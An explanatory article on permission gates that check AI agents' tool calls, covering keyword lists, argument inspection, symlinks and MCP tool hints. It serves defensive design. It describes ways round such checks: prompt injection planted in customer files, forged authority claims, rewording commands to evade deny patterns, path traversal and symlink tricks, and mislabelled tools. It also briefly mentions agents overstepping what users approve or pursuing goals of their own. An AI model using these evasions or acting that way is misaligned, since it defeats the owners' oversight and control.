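# Permission checks on AI agents' tool calls: keyword lists, argument inspection, role checks and a single gate

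## How a tool call is made, and what it means to check one

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading files, sending messages or moving money. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The program around the model, called the harness, receives the request and runs the function. In a permission check, code called the gate examines the call before the function runs and gives a verdict based on a set of rules called the policy.

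Gates mostly allow or block calls on three grounds: the words in the call, the values of its arguments, and the permissions of the person or agent on whose authority the model made it. Engineers usually write these rules as deterministic code outside the model, so that identical inputs always give the same result. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents for machine maintenance, describes this as the dominant pattern of defence. Designers of shared computers were already working on the underlying problem by 1972, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

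### One call, from request to effect

In a constructed example, a shop gives a support clerk an agent with three tools. `read_file` opens a file, `issue_refund` pays money back to a customer, and `archive_customer` takes a customer's record out of active use. The shop keeps its case files under `/cases/` and limits each refund to 200. The clerk asks the agent to read the file on a broken lamp and refund the customer 45.

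The harness sends the model the clerk's message, along with a description of each tool and a schema of the arguments it takes. The model first asks for the case file, gets the text back, and then replies with something like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_07",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "customer_id": "C-318", "amount": 45 }
}
```

The layout follows *Handle tool calls*, from Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models. The `name` picks the function, `input` holds the arguments, and `id` lets the harness match a result to its request. No refund has been issued yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness has to extract the name and arguments, call the real refund function, and send back a result block with the same `id` and either the function's output or an error message. The model reads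 the result and either makes another call or finishes. The harness repeats this cycle as long as the model's replies end with a tool request.

The obvious place for a gate is inside the harness, after it parses the JSON and before it calls the refund function. At that point the tool name and arguments are in machine-readable form, and a well-built harness also records whose session it is running. The check has to come before the call because, as *Kairos* (2026) points out, an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible as soon as the system sends it.

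A harness can also withhold a tool before the model writes anything. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context. A gate can also stand on the network path between the harness and the server that runs the tool. *Kairos* puts its monitor further out, where the agent's machine exchanges data with the rest of the world, because, it argues, a monitor at the point of tool dispatch can detect only the actions an agent declares. Some calls, such as the web searches that Anthropic executes on its own servers, never pass through the developer's harness before they run.

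Many tools sit on servers run by someone other than the agent's developer. A common standard for reaching them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced it in 2024. An MCP client inside the harness connects to a server and receives a list of tools with their names, descriptions and argument schemas. The model picks a tool, the client sends the request, and the server executes it. In an April 2026 post introducing a policy toolkit for agents, Microsoft objected that MCP has no built-in step for checking a call against a policy before it runs. The MCP specification requires the host application to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this, so the developer has to build the gate. The July 2026 version of MCP may make that a little easier, because every request is now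 self-describing and a gate should need less of the connection's history to interpret it.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is only a request

The simplest way to keep refunds under 200 is to write the limit into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation. The model will usually comply, but other text it reads can lead it to ignore the limit. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) describes how the system prompt, stored memory and tool output all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. A claim of authority inside an untrusted document therefore arrives in the same sequence as the developer's limit.

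A rule in the harness works on the finished call instead. It can be as simple as a line of code that compares `amount` with 200, and nothing in the model's context changes the result of that comparison. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that the program enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt shape only what the model tries to do.

How often prompt instructions fail is harder to establish. Microsoft ran 60 test prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against an agent protected only by prompt instructions. It reported a violation rate of 26.67%, which it interpreted as more than one in four adversarial attempts succeeding. The test was small and in-house, and Microsoft published it alongside its own remedy.

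Leong ran many more trials, and the results varied widely with the set-up. When the system prompt granted read-only access and prohibited deletion, 15 models still issued the delete call in 1.76% of 7,500 trials, and 14 of the 15 counted as resistant. Under a laxer prompt that did not forbid deletion, the vulnerable models issued the delete call in 40 to 100% of trials of one fixed attack with a forged claim of authority. Another 14,294 trials under the laxer prompt, with 50 different wordings, gave an average rate of 1.21% counting only delete calls that name the protected directory or something inside it, 12.9% including calls on a parent directory, and 20.2% for any delete call. Leong is an independent researcher and released no code or data with the current version, so outsiders cannot yet check these figures. If they are right, they suggest that failures are much rarer under a firm prompt,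 though the low-failure trials also used different wordings, which may explain part of the difference. They also suggest that no single failure rate applies to prompts in general.

Leong also built an external monitor and tested it in 1,350 sandbox trials. It rejected all 750 records that were forged, tampered with, replayed or unsigned, and the agent removed no file outside the scope of its permission, despite 83 attempts to do so. Leong cautions that these results show that deterministic checks did what their code specifies, not how well they would hold up against an attacker who adapts. A second limit is that in 31 of 42 trials, a party with a valid permission got files deleted inside the permitted scope. The monitor applied its rule correctly in those trials, but the rule did not cover whether anybody should have wanted the deletion.

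### Three verdicts

A gate can return one of three decisions. If it returns *allow*, the harness runs the call without consulting anyone. If it returns *ask*, the harness holds the call until somebody approves or rejects it. If it returns *deny*, the harness doesn't run the call. Claude Code has a type of rule for each decision, and Microsoft's toolkit offers the same three. Some designs leave out *ask*. For example, each layer of ARM, the monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026), either passes a call or denies it.

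A denial does not have to end the agent's run. The harness can return it to the model as the result of the call, and the model then chooses its next step, which may be a different call with the same goal. *Kairos* explains that the agent has to learn of a refusal because otherwise it continues as though the effect had taken place. In the shop, an agent that wrongly assumes a refund was paid will tell the customer so.

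### Two threats

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, it may honestly misjudge what an action will affect, text planted in something it reads may hijack it, or the model may be pursuing its own goal. For someone designing a gate, the useful way to divide these cases is by whether anything is trying to get past it.

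The first two reasons involve no adversary, and both count here as honest mistakes. Anthropic describes a slightly adapted case from its internal incident log in which a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The support agent could as easily confuse two customers called Martin, or write 450 instead of 45.

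Planted text is a form of prompt injection, in which material the agent reads steers it towards actions its user did not request. The shop is exposed to it because customers write part of the case files. A customer could put instructions for the agent into a complaint, and the clerk, who asked only for a summary, might never read them. A model with goals of its own would pose much the same problem to the gate. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language for agents, accordingly sets the standard that the monitor should block calls that violate the policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

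Anthropic argues that the defence is to block the action, whatever caused it. That is right for a single call, since a refund of 450 does the same damage whether it came from a mistake or an attack. But a gate that stops mistakes may still miss attacks, because an attacker, unlike a confused model, will look for a spelling that the rule overlooks. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, complained that in the commercial systems of the day "the controls that do exist are there to contain accidents or errors", because their designers had assumed a benign environment. Testing a gate on ordinary mistakes therefore gives little evidence of how it will perform against injection.

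### What the gate inherits from operating systems

Anderson's study, written with a panel of experts for the US Air Force, dealt with people of different security clearances who shared one computer. The concern was a user who already had legitimate access and could write programs, so keeping outsiders off the machine didn't help. An agent with working tools is in a similar position to that user.

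The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user or program may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He then assessed GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, against these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while doing work on a user's behalf. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

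Developers now claim the same three properties for agent gates. According to *Causality Laundering*, ARM is always invoked because it is the only MCP proxy between the model's client and the tool server, tamper-proof because it runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, and verifiable because each of its four layers can be tested separately. The paper acknowledges that the first property depends on the deployment. It no longer holds if somebody gives the agent another route to the tools.

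Three years after Anderson's report, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles, three of which matter most here.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit damage when something goes wrong. The clerk's agent has to read case files but has no evident need to read the shop's payroll.

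Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless someone has explicitly permitted it. For tool calls, this is known as default deny, and it means the gate refuses any call that no rule allows. The argument for it is that mistakes are easier to notice. A faulty rule that grants access tends to refuse something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a faulty rule that forbids access tends to let something through without anyone noticing in normal use.

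Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder drew two consequences that apply directly to tool calls. First, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which is awkward when an agent acts for a clerk but is influenced by a customer's letter. Second, designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. A clerk who ticks "don't ask again" creates such a remembered result. They thought their principles worked best as warnings rather than absolute rules, and that a design which broke one deserved a careful second look.

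The last borrowed idea is to separate deciding from enforcing. Yavatkar (1999), in *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control*, a network engineering paper, used the term "policy decision point" for the place where a system makes policy decisions and "policy enforcement point" for the place where it carries them out. In the shop's harness, the decision point could be one function that takes the tool name, the arguments and the clerk's identity and returns a verdict. The enforcement point is the code that runs `issue_refund` only if that verdict was *allow*. This separation lets the shop test the function on thousands of invented calls without issuing any refunds, and lets several agents share one policy. When something goes wrong, the shop can check both whether the verdict was correct and whether the harness followed it.

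Neither half can make up for a gap in the policy. *Agenra*, whose core functions have machine-checked proofs, states that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. If the shop never writes down its limit of 200, even a flawless gate will allow a payment of 450.

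## Keyword lists: judging a call by the words in it

A keyword list is a set of words or text patterns that mark a tool or command as sensitive, forbidden or safe. It is the quickest kind of policy to write because nobody has to study what each tool does. For example, a shop that worries about losing records can set its gate to block any tool with "delete" in its name.

Developers use these lists in three ways. They flag a tool as sensitive if its name contains a word such as "delete" or "send". They allow or deny shell commands by matching them against text patterns. They also rely on labels supplied by a tool's author, such as the MCP hints that mark a tool as read-only or destructive.

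A keyword rule is a yes-or-no test on the text of a call. Harm depends on the call's effect, which depends on the text, the code behind the tool and the state of the world when the call runs. Different texts can have the same effect, so a rule that lists one wording misses the others. The same word can also appear in calls with different effects, so a rule that lists it stops some harmless ones. Adding words to the list reduces the misses but increases the false alarms. No list can prevent every error, because a harmful call can have the same text as a correct one. For example, if the shop's agent calls `issue_refund` twice with customer C-318 and an amount of 45, the first call is correct and the second pays the customer again.

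### Flagging tools by name

Suppose the shop's list contains "delete", "remove", "send" and "pay". None of the agent's three tools matches, even though `archive_customer` takes a customer's record out of active use and `issue_refund` moves money. If the shop later adds `get_sender_address` and `preview_delete`, which only display information, both match. Matching whole words instead of runs of letters clears `get_sender_address` but still flags `preview_delete`.

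Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, measured how much such a rule can miss. They took 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry and wrote a program that flagged a tool as possibly destructive based on its verb, its description, its author's labels or signs of a confirmation step. They also listed every tool in 40 of the repositories. In those 40, the program missed 83% of the destructive tools, even though it used more information than a list of names.

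That figure should be read with caution because the researchers built the program to draw a sample, not to guard anything. They also defined "destructive" widely, to cover any tool that can, in some call, irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Language models labelled the tools in the main sample, and when two people checked 60 of them, the models proved slightly too strict. A team that tunes its list to three tools it knows well should do much better, but a developer who connects an agent to dozens of unfamiliar servers will probably get results close to the program's.

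Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls for unique tool names only within a single server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. A rule about names should therefore identify the server as well. Because a server can change its list of tools, the gate also has to reapply the rule whenever the list changes.

### How many of the flags are right

Harmful calls are usually rare, which makes a flagged call much less likely to be harmful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, 20 of them harmful, and the keyword list flags 60% of the harmful calls and 15% of the harmless ones. It then flags 12 harmful calls and 147 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged calls are harmful.

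| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless calls | 147 | 833 | 980 |
| All calls | 159 | 841 | 1,000 |

The list produces 159 flags, of which 12 are right, or about 7.5%. Eight harmful calls go through. In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful calls that the list catches and *f* the share of harmless calls that it flags, then

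share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* at 2%, harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on *f*. If the list caught all 20 harmful calls but still flagged 15% of the harmless ones, only 12% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at the original catch rate, the list could flag at most about 1.2% of the harmless calls.

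If the gate denies every flagged call, it blocks 147 legitimate actions to prevent 12 harmful ones. If it asks a person to approve them instead, that person has to answer 159 questions, and people tend to stop reading such questions when many are needless. The 60% catch rate also applies to calls that nobody has shaped to get past the list. Someone who plants instructions in a case file and can guess the listed words will try to trigger harmful calls like the 40% that the list misses.

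### How Claude Code matches a command

Many coding agents have a tool that runs any shell command. The gate can learn almost nothing about a particular call from the tool's name, so it has to examine the command. Claude Code's main tool of this kind is `Bash`, and Anthropic describes in detail how Claude Code compares rules with commands.

A rule names the tool and puts a pattern in parentheses. Without an asterisk, the pattern matches one exact command. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, so `Bash(git log *)` covers every use of `git log`, which displays a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` covers everything the version-control program `git` can do. `Bash(ls*)` covers both the file-listing command `ls` and the unrelated program `lsof`, but adding a space before the asterisk, as in `Bash(ls *)`, excludes `lsof`.

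One line can contain several commands joined by operators such as `&&`, which runs the next command if the previous one succeeds. With a plain text comparison, an unapproved command could run because the line starts with an approved one. Claude Code avoids this by splitting the line at the operators and checking each part. It also checks nested commands when it applies deny and ask rules. If a user approves `git status && npm test` and ticks "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test` alone, because `git status` only reads and needs no approval.

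Some programs exist only to run another command under certain conditions. For example, `timeout 30 npm test` runs the project's tests and stops them after 30 seconds. Claude Code strips a fixed set of these wrappers before it checks a command against its rules, so a rule about `npm test` still applies. The set leaves out programs that run commands inside a development environment. An allow rule that names such a program and ends in an asterisk approves any command that follows, so Anthropic advises users to write a separate rule for each inner command they want to permit.

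Allow rules have to meet stricter conditions than deny and ask rules:

| | Allow rule | Deny or ask rule |
|---|---|---|
| Several commands on one line | Every part needs permission | One matching part is enough |
| Variable settings before the command | Matches only past certain settings known to be safe | Matches past any setting |
| Asterisk in a tool's name | Only after the name of a specific MCP server | Anywhere |
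| Test on the value of one parameter | Not available | Available |

The differences all arise because one bad element is enough to make a call harmful, so finding a good element doesn't show that the call is safe. Anthropic gives this reason for the last row of the table, where an allow rule about one parameter would leave the rest of the call unchecked.

Parsing sometimes fails, because shell syntax is intricate and a model can write malformed lines. When Claude Code cannot fully analyse a command, it asks the user for approval. In manual permission mode, it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters, which are too long for its analysis to handle. This applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to cases where the gate is uncertain. Other harnesses also parse commands. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding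 harnesses and listed "syntax-aware command permissioning" among their recurring designs.

After all this parsing, the check still compares text. Anthropic states that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A command written differently can start the same program without matching the pattern. Anthropic also calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". For limits that must hold however a command is written, Anthropic points users to the sandbox, in which the operating system restricts file and network access. Users can also attach their own script to inspect the full command, and Claude Code has separate rules for file paths and web addresses.

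### Why a gap in an allowlist does less damage

An allowlist names the calls that may run, and a denylist names those that may not. Both will be incomplete, but the omissions have different consequences, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's case for default deny. If the shop's denylist omits a harmful command, the command runs, whereas if its allowlist omits a harmless one, the clerk has to answer a question or is refused until the shop adds the entry.

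The two lists also differ in how much they must cover. A job needs a limited number of commands, and the people who do it can name most of them. The ways to cause a particular kind of damage depend on every program on the machine, and each new installation can add more. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 public denylists and found that 69.0 to 98.6% of the lists aimed at a file operation did not fully block it, depending on the type of operation.

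Allowlists are safer than denylists only when an entry is missing. An allow entry that covers too much is as dangerous as a missing denylist entry, and it is easy to write by accident. A user may write `git * main` with one harmless operation in mind, but the asterisk matches every `git` operation. Claude Code displays a warning at startup when an allow rule has an asterisk in that position.

A gate also needs a rule for calls that appear on neither list. *Permissions*, part of the software company Docker's documentation for its agent harness, describes four modes for such calls. The harness labels each call safe, destructive or unknown, using lists of shell commands and labels supplied by tool authors. In *strict* mode it asks for approval every time. In *balanced* mode it runs safe calls and asks about the rest. In *restricted* mode, which Docker intends for unattended use, it runs safe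 calls and denies the rest. In *autonomous* mode it runs all three kinds, leaving only deny rules and a few mandatory checks in place. If a harmful call is missing from the denylist, the harness will therefore ask about it in *balanced* mode but probably run it in *autonomous* mode.

### Labels from the tool's author

The developer of `archive_customer` knows what the tool does to a record and could declare it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides four optional labels, called hints, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. The protocol's maintainers describe the defaults as deliberately cautious (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a tool has no hints, the client should assume that it makes changes, that they may be destructive, that repeating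 a call is unsafe, and that the tool reaches outside systems.

Coverage is patchy. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports annotations, the part of a tool's definition that holds the hints, on only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%). In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official registry and found that servers commonly send the annotation fields, but that the hints are coarse. The two studies' different samples may explain the gap in coverage. A hint applies to a whole tool rather than an individual call, so whoever writes a tool that can run any database query has to choose one label for queries that read a table and queries that erase it.

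Most applications make little use of the hints. Yao and colleagues traced how 41 open-source applications and developer kits handle an ordinary MCP call by default. In 39 of them, the destructive hint made no difference. Most never ask the user about a call, and some ask about nearly every one. The clear exception was Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which uses the hints to decide whether to ask.

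The same study estimated what would happen if applications applied the cautious defaults. The researchers paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool currently runs without enforced approval. If every application asked for approval before running any tool without a read-only or non-destructive label, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that their authors labelled as safe. Including destructive tools that the researchers' program failed to flag would raise the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 applications and kits.

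However, among tools that the program had flagged but that proved harmless, the share that would trigger a question also rises, from 32.5% to 82.6%. An application can therefore get most of the safety from the labels without new technology, but only if its users accept being asked about most harmless tools too, or if authors label those tools properly.

A server can also mislabel a tool deliberately, for example by declaring it read-only when it deletes files. The MCP specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, goes further and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. During the original review of the proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag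 it can't trust.

A partial answer is for the gate to let an unknown server's hints make a verdict stricter, but to ignore any hint that would relax it. A dishonest server gains little by claiming that its tool is destructive, whereas if it claims the tool is safe, the client may skip a question. This approach leads to some extra questions. It is looser than the reference page's blanket rule, but it doesn't give a lying server a way past the gate.

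Hints can be more useful on servers that a company runs itself, because the company controls both the label and the code and can fix a wrong label like any other bug. Even then, the Model Context Protocol maintainers advise developers to rely on deterministic controls for safety guarantees. They also point out that a label on one tool doesn't cover the risks created by other tools in the session. For example, a tool that searches email is riskier when the agent can also send what it finds to a stranger.

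### What word lists do well

Checking a call against a keyword list takes almost no time, needs no call to a model and gives the same result every time, and the gate can show exactly which entry matched. This makes keyword lists useful for triage, which means deciding which calls deserve a slower and more expensive check. In the invented case above, a flagged call is about eight times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one. The list helps a team that has time to examine 159 calls but not 1,000, provided the team can accept missing the eight harmful calls that the list doesn't flag.

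Keyword lists also catch accidents. A confused model will usually write the ordinary form of a command, which the rule's author is most likely to have listed. In Anthropic's incident with the computing cluster, where the agent picked the wrong job and tried to delete it, a rule that asked before any deletion could have shown the user the job's name in time. Docker likewise states that its permissions help prevent accidental operations but that nobody should rely on them as a security boundary for an untrusted agent.

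Keyword lists are most reliable when they remove whole tools. In Claude Code, the deny rule `mcp__*` removes every tool from every MCP server. The model cannot get around this rule by rewording the call, as it might with a shell command, because the harness uses the tool's name to find the function to run. The person writing a rule can still get the name wrong. For example, Claude Code displays one of its tools as "Stop Task", but a rule has to use the internal name `TaskStop`. Claude Code usually shows a warning at startup if a plain name in a deny rule matches no known tool.

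Removing a tool may not stop an agent from doing the same thing with another tool. For example, an agent that loses its web-fetching tool but keeps a shell can still reach the network. The shop's agent has no shell, and neither `read_file` nor `issue_refund` can archive a customer, so denying `archive_customer` by name is enough to prevent the agent from archiving anyone.

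## Argument inspection: judging a call by what it would touch

A rule that goes by a tool's name treats all `read_file` calls alike, although one may open a customer's complaint and the next the payroll. Argument inspection looks at the values in the call, such as paths, addresses and amounts. The gate and the harness do the work in four steps:

1. Validate the arguments against the tool's schema.
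2. Reduce each value to canonical form, the single standard spelling for values that mean the same thing.
3. Compare the canonical value with the rule.
4. Execute exactly the value that passed the comparison.

Suppose the shop lets its agent read anything under `/cases/` and nothing under `/payroll/`, and a tool call from the model contains the path `/cases/318/../../payroll/march.csv`. The path satisfies the schema because it is a string, and a gate that compared the raw text would allow it because it starts with `/cases/`. But each `..` means "go up one directory", so the canonical form is `/payroll/march.csv`, which the gate denies. If the harness allows a call after checking the canonical path but hands the tool the original text, the tool interprets that text again and may reach a different file.

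### What the schema settles

The input schema for `issue_refund` would require a string called `customer_id` and a number called `amount`. Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs. If a value has the wrong format or is out of range, the server returns an error to the model so that it can correct the call and try again.

A schema can also reject arguments it doesn't list, through the setting `"additionalProperties": false`. Without that setting, extra fields pass, so a gate with rules only for `customer_id` and `amount` could let through a third field, such as `pay_to`, that the refund function also uses.

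Types affect the comparison too. In alphabetical order "1000" comes before "200", so a limit of 200 that is compared as text would let a refund of 1,000 through. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a policy service for agents that avoids this by converting each argument to a type in Cedar, its policy language, before applying any rules. According to AWS, integers, decimals, strings and true-or-false values in the schema each become the matching Cedar type.

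Schemas alone seem to stop little misuse. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) replayed sequences of tool calls through simulated tools and altered a fifth of the eligible calls, for example by pointing a file operation outside the workspace. They tested five levels of policy, with 45 runs each. Schema validation blocked none of the unsafe calls, and adding allow and deny lists of tools made no difference. When the policy also constrained argument values and limited calls and retries, it blocked 59.7% of the unsafe calls, but task success fell from 35.6% to 13.3% and the gate denied 6.7% of harmless calls.

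These figures are rough, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of argument constraints from that of budgets. It replayed sequences of calls without a language model, so nothing could choose a permitted path after a refusal, and the results probably overstate how many tasks a working agent would lose. The zero for schema validation is also odd, because the injected misuses included values of the wrong type, which a schema check should catch. Perhaps the measure didn't count them as unsafe. The broad result is still plausible, since a schema check that only requires a string would accept `/payroll/march.csv`.

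### Canonical form

Most values can be written in several ways. On Windows, Claude Code rewrites `C:\Users\alice` as `/c/Users/alice` before it compares paths. In PowerShell, the Windows command shell, it replaces common aliases with the command's full name, so one rule covers the command and those aliases.

Its rules about single parameters skip this step and compare the literal text that the model sent, so a rule against the model name `opus` misses a call that gives the same model's full identifier. Whoever writes such a rule has to list every spelling, as with a keyword list.

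Paths in rules need to be resolved to their real locations, just like paths in a call's arguments. On macOS, `/etc` points to `/private/etc`. Anthropic notes that a Claude Code rule denying reads under `/etc` now also covers the real location, but earlier versions let a request through if it used the real path.

### File paths

The file that a relative path such as `318/letter.txt` refers to depends on the directory from which the tool will start. The gate joins the path to that directory and then has to resolve any `..` segments. The obvious method is to delete each `..` from the text, together with the name before it.

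That can give the wrong answer when the name belongs to a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location. Suppose `/cases/current` links to `/archive/2025`. Editing the text turns `/cases/current/../index.txt` into `/cases/index.txt`, but Linux follows the link before it goes up a directory, so it opens `/archive/index.txt`. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, a post on the Go programming language's blog, points out that Windows resolves the `..` before following the link. The gate therefore has to use the file system to resolve the path, and it has to run on the same machine as the tool, because a gate on a different machine can check only the text.

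Patterns in rules also have a starting point, or anchor. In Claude Code, a pattern that begins with one slash starts from a directory tied to the rule's settings file, while one that begins with two slashes starts from the root of the file system. A user who adds the deny rule `Read(/secrets/**)` to their personal settings therefore blocks a `secrets` folder inside Claude Code's settings directory and leaves the project's `secrets` folder readable. Trying to read a file that the rule should block would reveal the mistake.

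Some patterns match more folders in a deny rule than in an allow rule. As an allow rule, `Edit(src/**)` covers only the `src` folder directly under the current directory, but as a deny rule it covers every `src` folder at any depth below it. If the person writing the rule forgets about a nested `src` folder, the result is a needless refusal rather than an unintended permission.

Claude Code applies the same bias to symbolic links. It checks both the requested path and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, but a deny rule applies if either does.

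For example, suppose a customer sends the shop an archive containing a link called `photo.jpg` that points to `/payroll/march.csv`. The shop unpacks the archive into `/cases/318/`, and the agent then asks for `/cases/318/photo.jpg`.

| | Requested path: `/cases/318/photo.jpg` | Resolved path: `/payroll/march.csv` | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow `/cases/` | Match | No match | No, because both must match |
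| Deny `/payroll/` | No match | Match | Yes, because one is enough |

The allow rule must match both the link's own path and the path of the file it leads to, while the deny rule needs to match only one. If one match were enough for the allow rule, a link in an allowed folder would make the payroll readable. The deny rule would miss the payroll behind that same link if it needed both matches. These rules also block some harmless reads. When a link under `/payroll/` leads to an ordinary case file, the check refuses it, and the clerk has to ask for the file by its own path.

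Writing needs more care than reading. If the model tries to edit a path that is itself a symbolic link, Claude Code's editing tools reject the call and direct the model to the link's target. Its file tools also reject any path they can't resolve, such as when two links point to each other.

### Between the check and the opening

A resolved path describes the file system at one moment. If someone replaces a folder on the path with a link after the check, the program opens whatever the new link points to. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. As Neil explains, a program that resolves every link and then opens the result by name still has the gap, because the system looks up the name again when the program opens it.

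Claude Code's file tools check a file's path twice. The permission check approves the location that the path resolves to, and when the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still resolves there.

An operating system can go further and check the path as it opens the file. The Linux man page *openat2(2)* describes a system call that takes a directory and a condition. With the condition `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the kernel refuses to open the file if any step in the lookup leaves that directory. If a race prevents the kernel from ruling out an escape through `..`, the call returns an error and the program can try again. A stricter condition rejects every symbolic link, but using it everywhere would break working systems because such links are so common.

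Go has a similar feature, `os.Root`, which permits links that stay inside the chosen directory and blocks those that leave it. It doesn't stop a path from crossing into another file system mounted inside the directory. Neil accepts that gap because ordinary users can't create such mounts.

The gap is usually a fraction of a second, but after an *ask* verdict it can last an hour while the harness waits for a person. Once the person approves, the harness should repeat the check on the values they saw.

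A similar gap can open between two calls. The shop's agent might read that a customer has had no refund, but another clerk might pay the customer before the agent issues one. Both of the agent's calls pass inspection, even though the second relies on outdated information. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes three remedies: rewriting the user's prompt so that the agent is less likely to plan such a sequence, watching for risky pairs of tools, and replacing each risky pair with one tool that checks and acts together. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combining them reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks. The shop could do better in this case by having `issue_refund` look up the order and pay within a single database transaction.

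### Network names

A rule about where an agent may send or fetch data usually concerns the host, the part of a web address that identifies the server. The gate has to parse the address and compare only the host, because searching the whole address for `example.com` would also accept addresses that contain it elsewhere.

Ownership of host names runs from right to left. Whoever controls `example.com` controls every name that ends in `.example.com`, but a stranger can put the word "example" at the front of a name under their own domain. Claude Code's rules for fetching web pages follow that structure:

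| Rule covers | Matches | Doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | `example.com` | `api.example.com` |
| `*.example.com` | `api.example.com`, `a.b.example.com` | `example.com` |
| `example.*` | `example.org` | `example.evil.com` |

It ignores capital letters and a final dot, which don't change the host. In the last row, the asterisk can't match a dot. This excludes only some of the domains that an attacker could register, though Anthropic says it keeps the pattern from matching such domains. The pattern still accepts `example` followed by any single ending, and a company is unlikely to own all of those domains, so naming each domain is safer.

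A server can redirect a request to another address, and many clients follow automatically, even though the gate approved only the first host. To prevent this, the harness has to turn off automatic redirects or submit each new address to the gate as if the model had requested it. The same applies to link-shortening services, because the gate can't identify the destination from the host in the call.

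On Windows, a file path can also name a folder on another computer, and just looking up such a network path can send the user's credentials to that computer. The gate itself could therefore send them when it reduces the path to canonical form. Claude Code has a separate check for reads from network paths, and recent versions ask the user even when an allow rule matches.

### Amounts and recipients

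Checking a business rule often takes only a comparison. The shop's rule is that `amount` must be at most 200. In an almost identical example from AWS, a policy permits a call to a refund tool if the user name is `refund-agent` and the amount is below 500. AWS's policy service, generally available since March 2026, evaluates such rules in a gateway between the agent and its tools. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) emphasizes that a security or compliance team can therefore change a limit without changing the agent's code.

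The hard part is deciding what to compare. A limit on `amount` needs a known currency and unit, because the gate can't otherwise distinguish 200 pence from 200 pounds. It also needs a lower bound, because a refund of −45 satisfies "at most 200" and might charge the customer. A recipient's bank account number could be well formed and belong to anyone, so the gate should check the shop's own records to confirm that this customer paid from that account.

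That test compares two values, as does a rule that a refund may not exceed the price of the order. A policy with access only to the current call can't apply either test. In AWS's service, an ordinary rule has access only to the tool's input, so the refund tool itself or a different kind of gate has to check the refund against the order. Detecting a series of five refunds of 199 requires a rule that also covers earlier calls.

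Some arguments are identifiers that a server issued earlier, such as a shopping basket number. Checking their format doesn't show whether the caller may use them. The Model Context Protocol advises servers to check the caller's permission on every call, because having an identifier doesn't itself grant access.

### Why one parameter can condemn a call but rarely clear it

One bad argument is enough to make a tool call harmful, just as one bad part is enough in a command line. If the shop forbids refunds above 200, a check can deny a call with `amount: 450`, whoever the customer is. It can't allow a call with `amount: 45` based on the amount alone, because the money might go to the wrong person. A check can therefore deny a call because of one value, but it has to account for every value that affects the outcome before allowing one.

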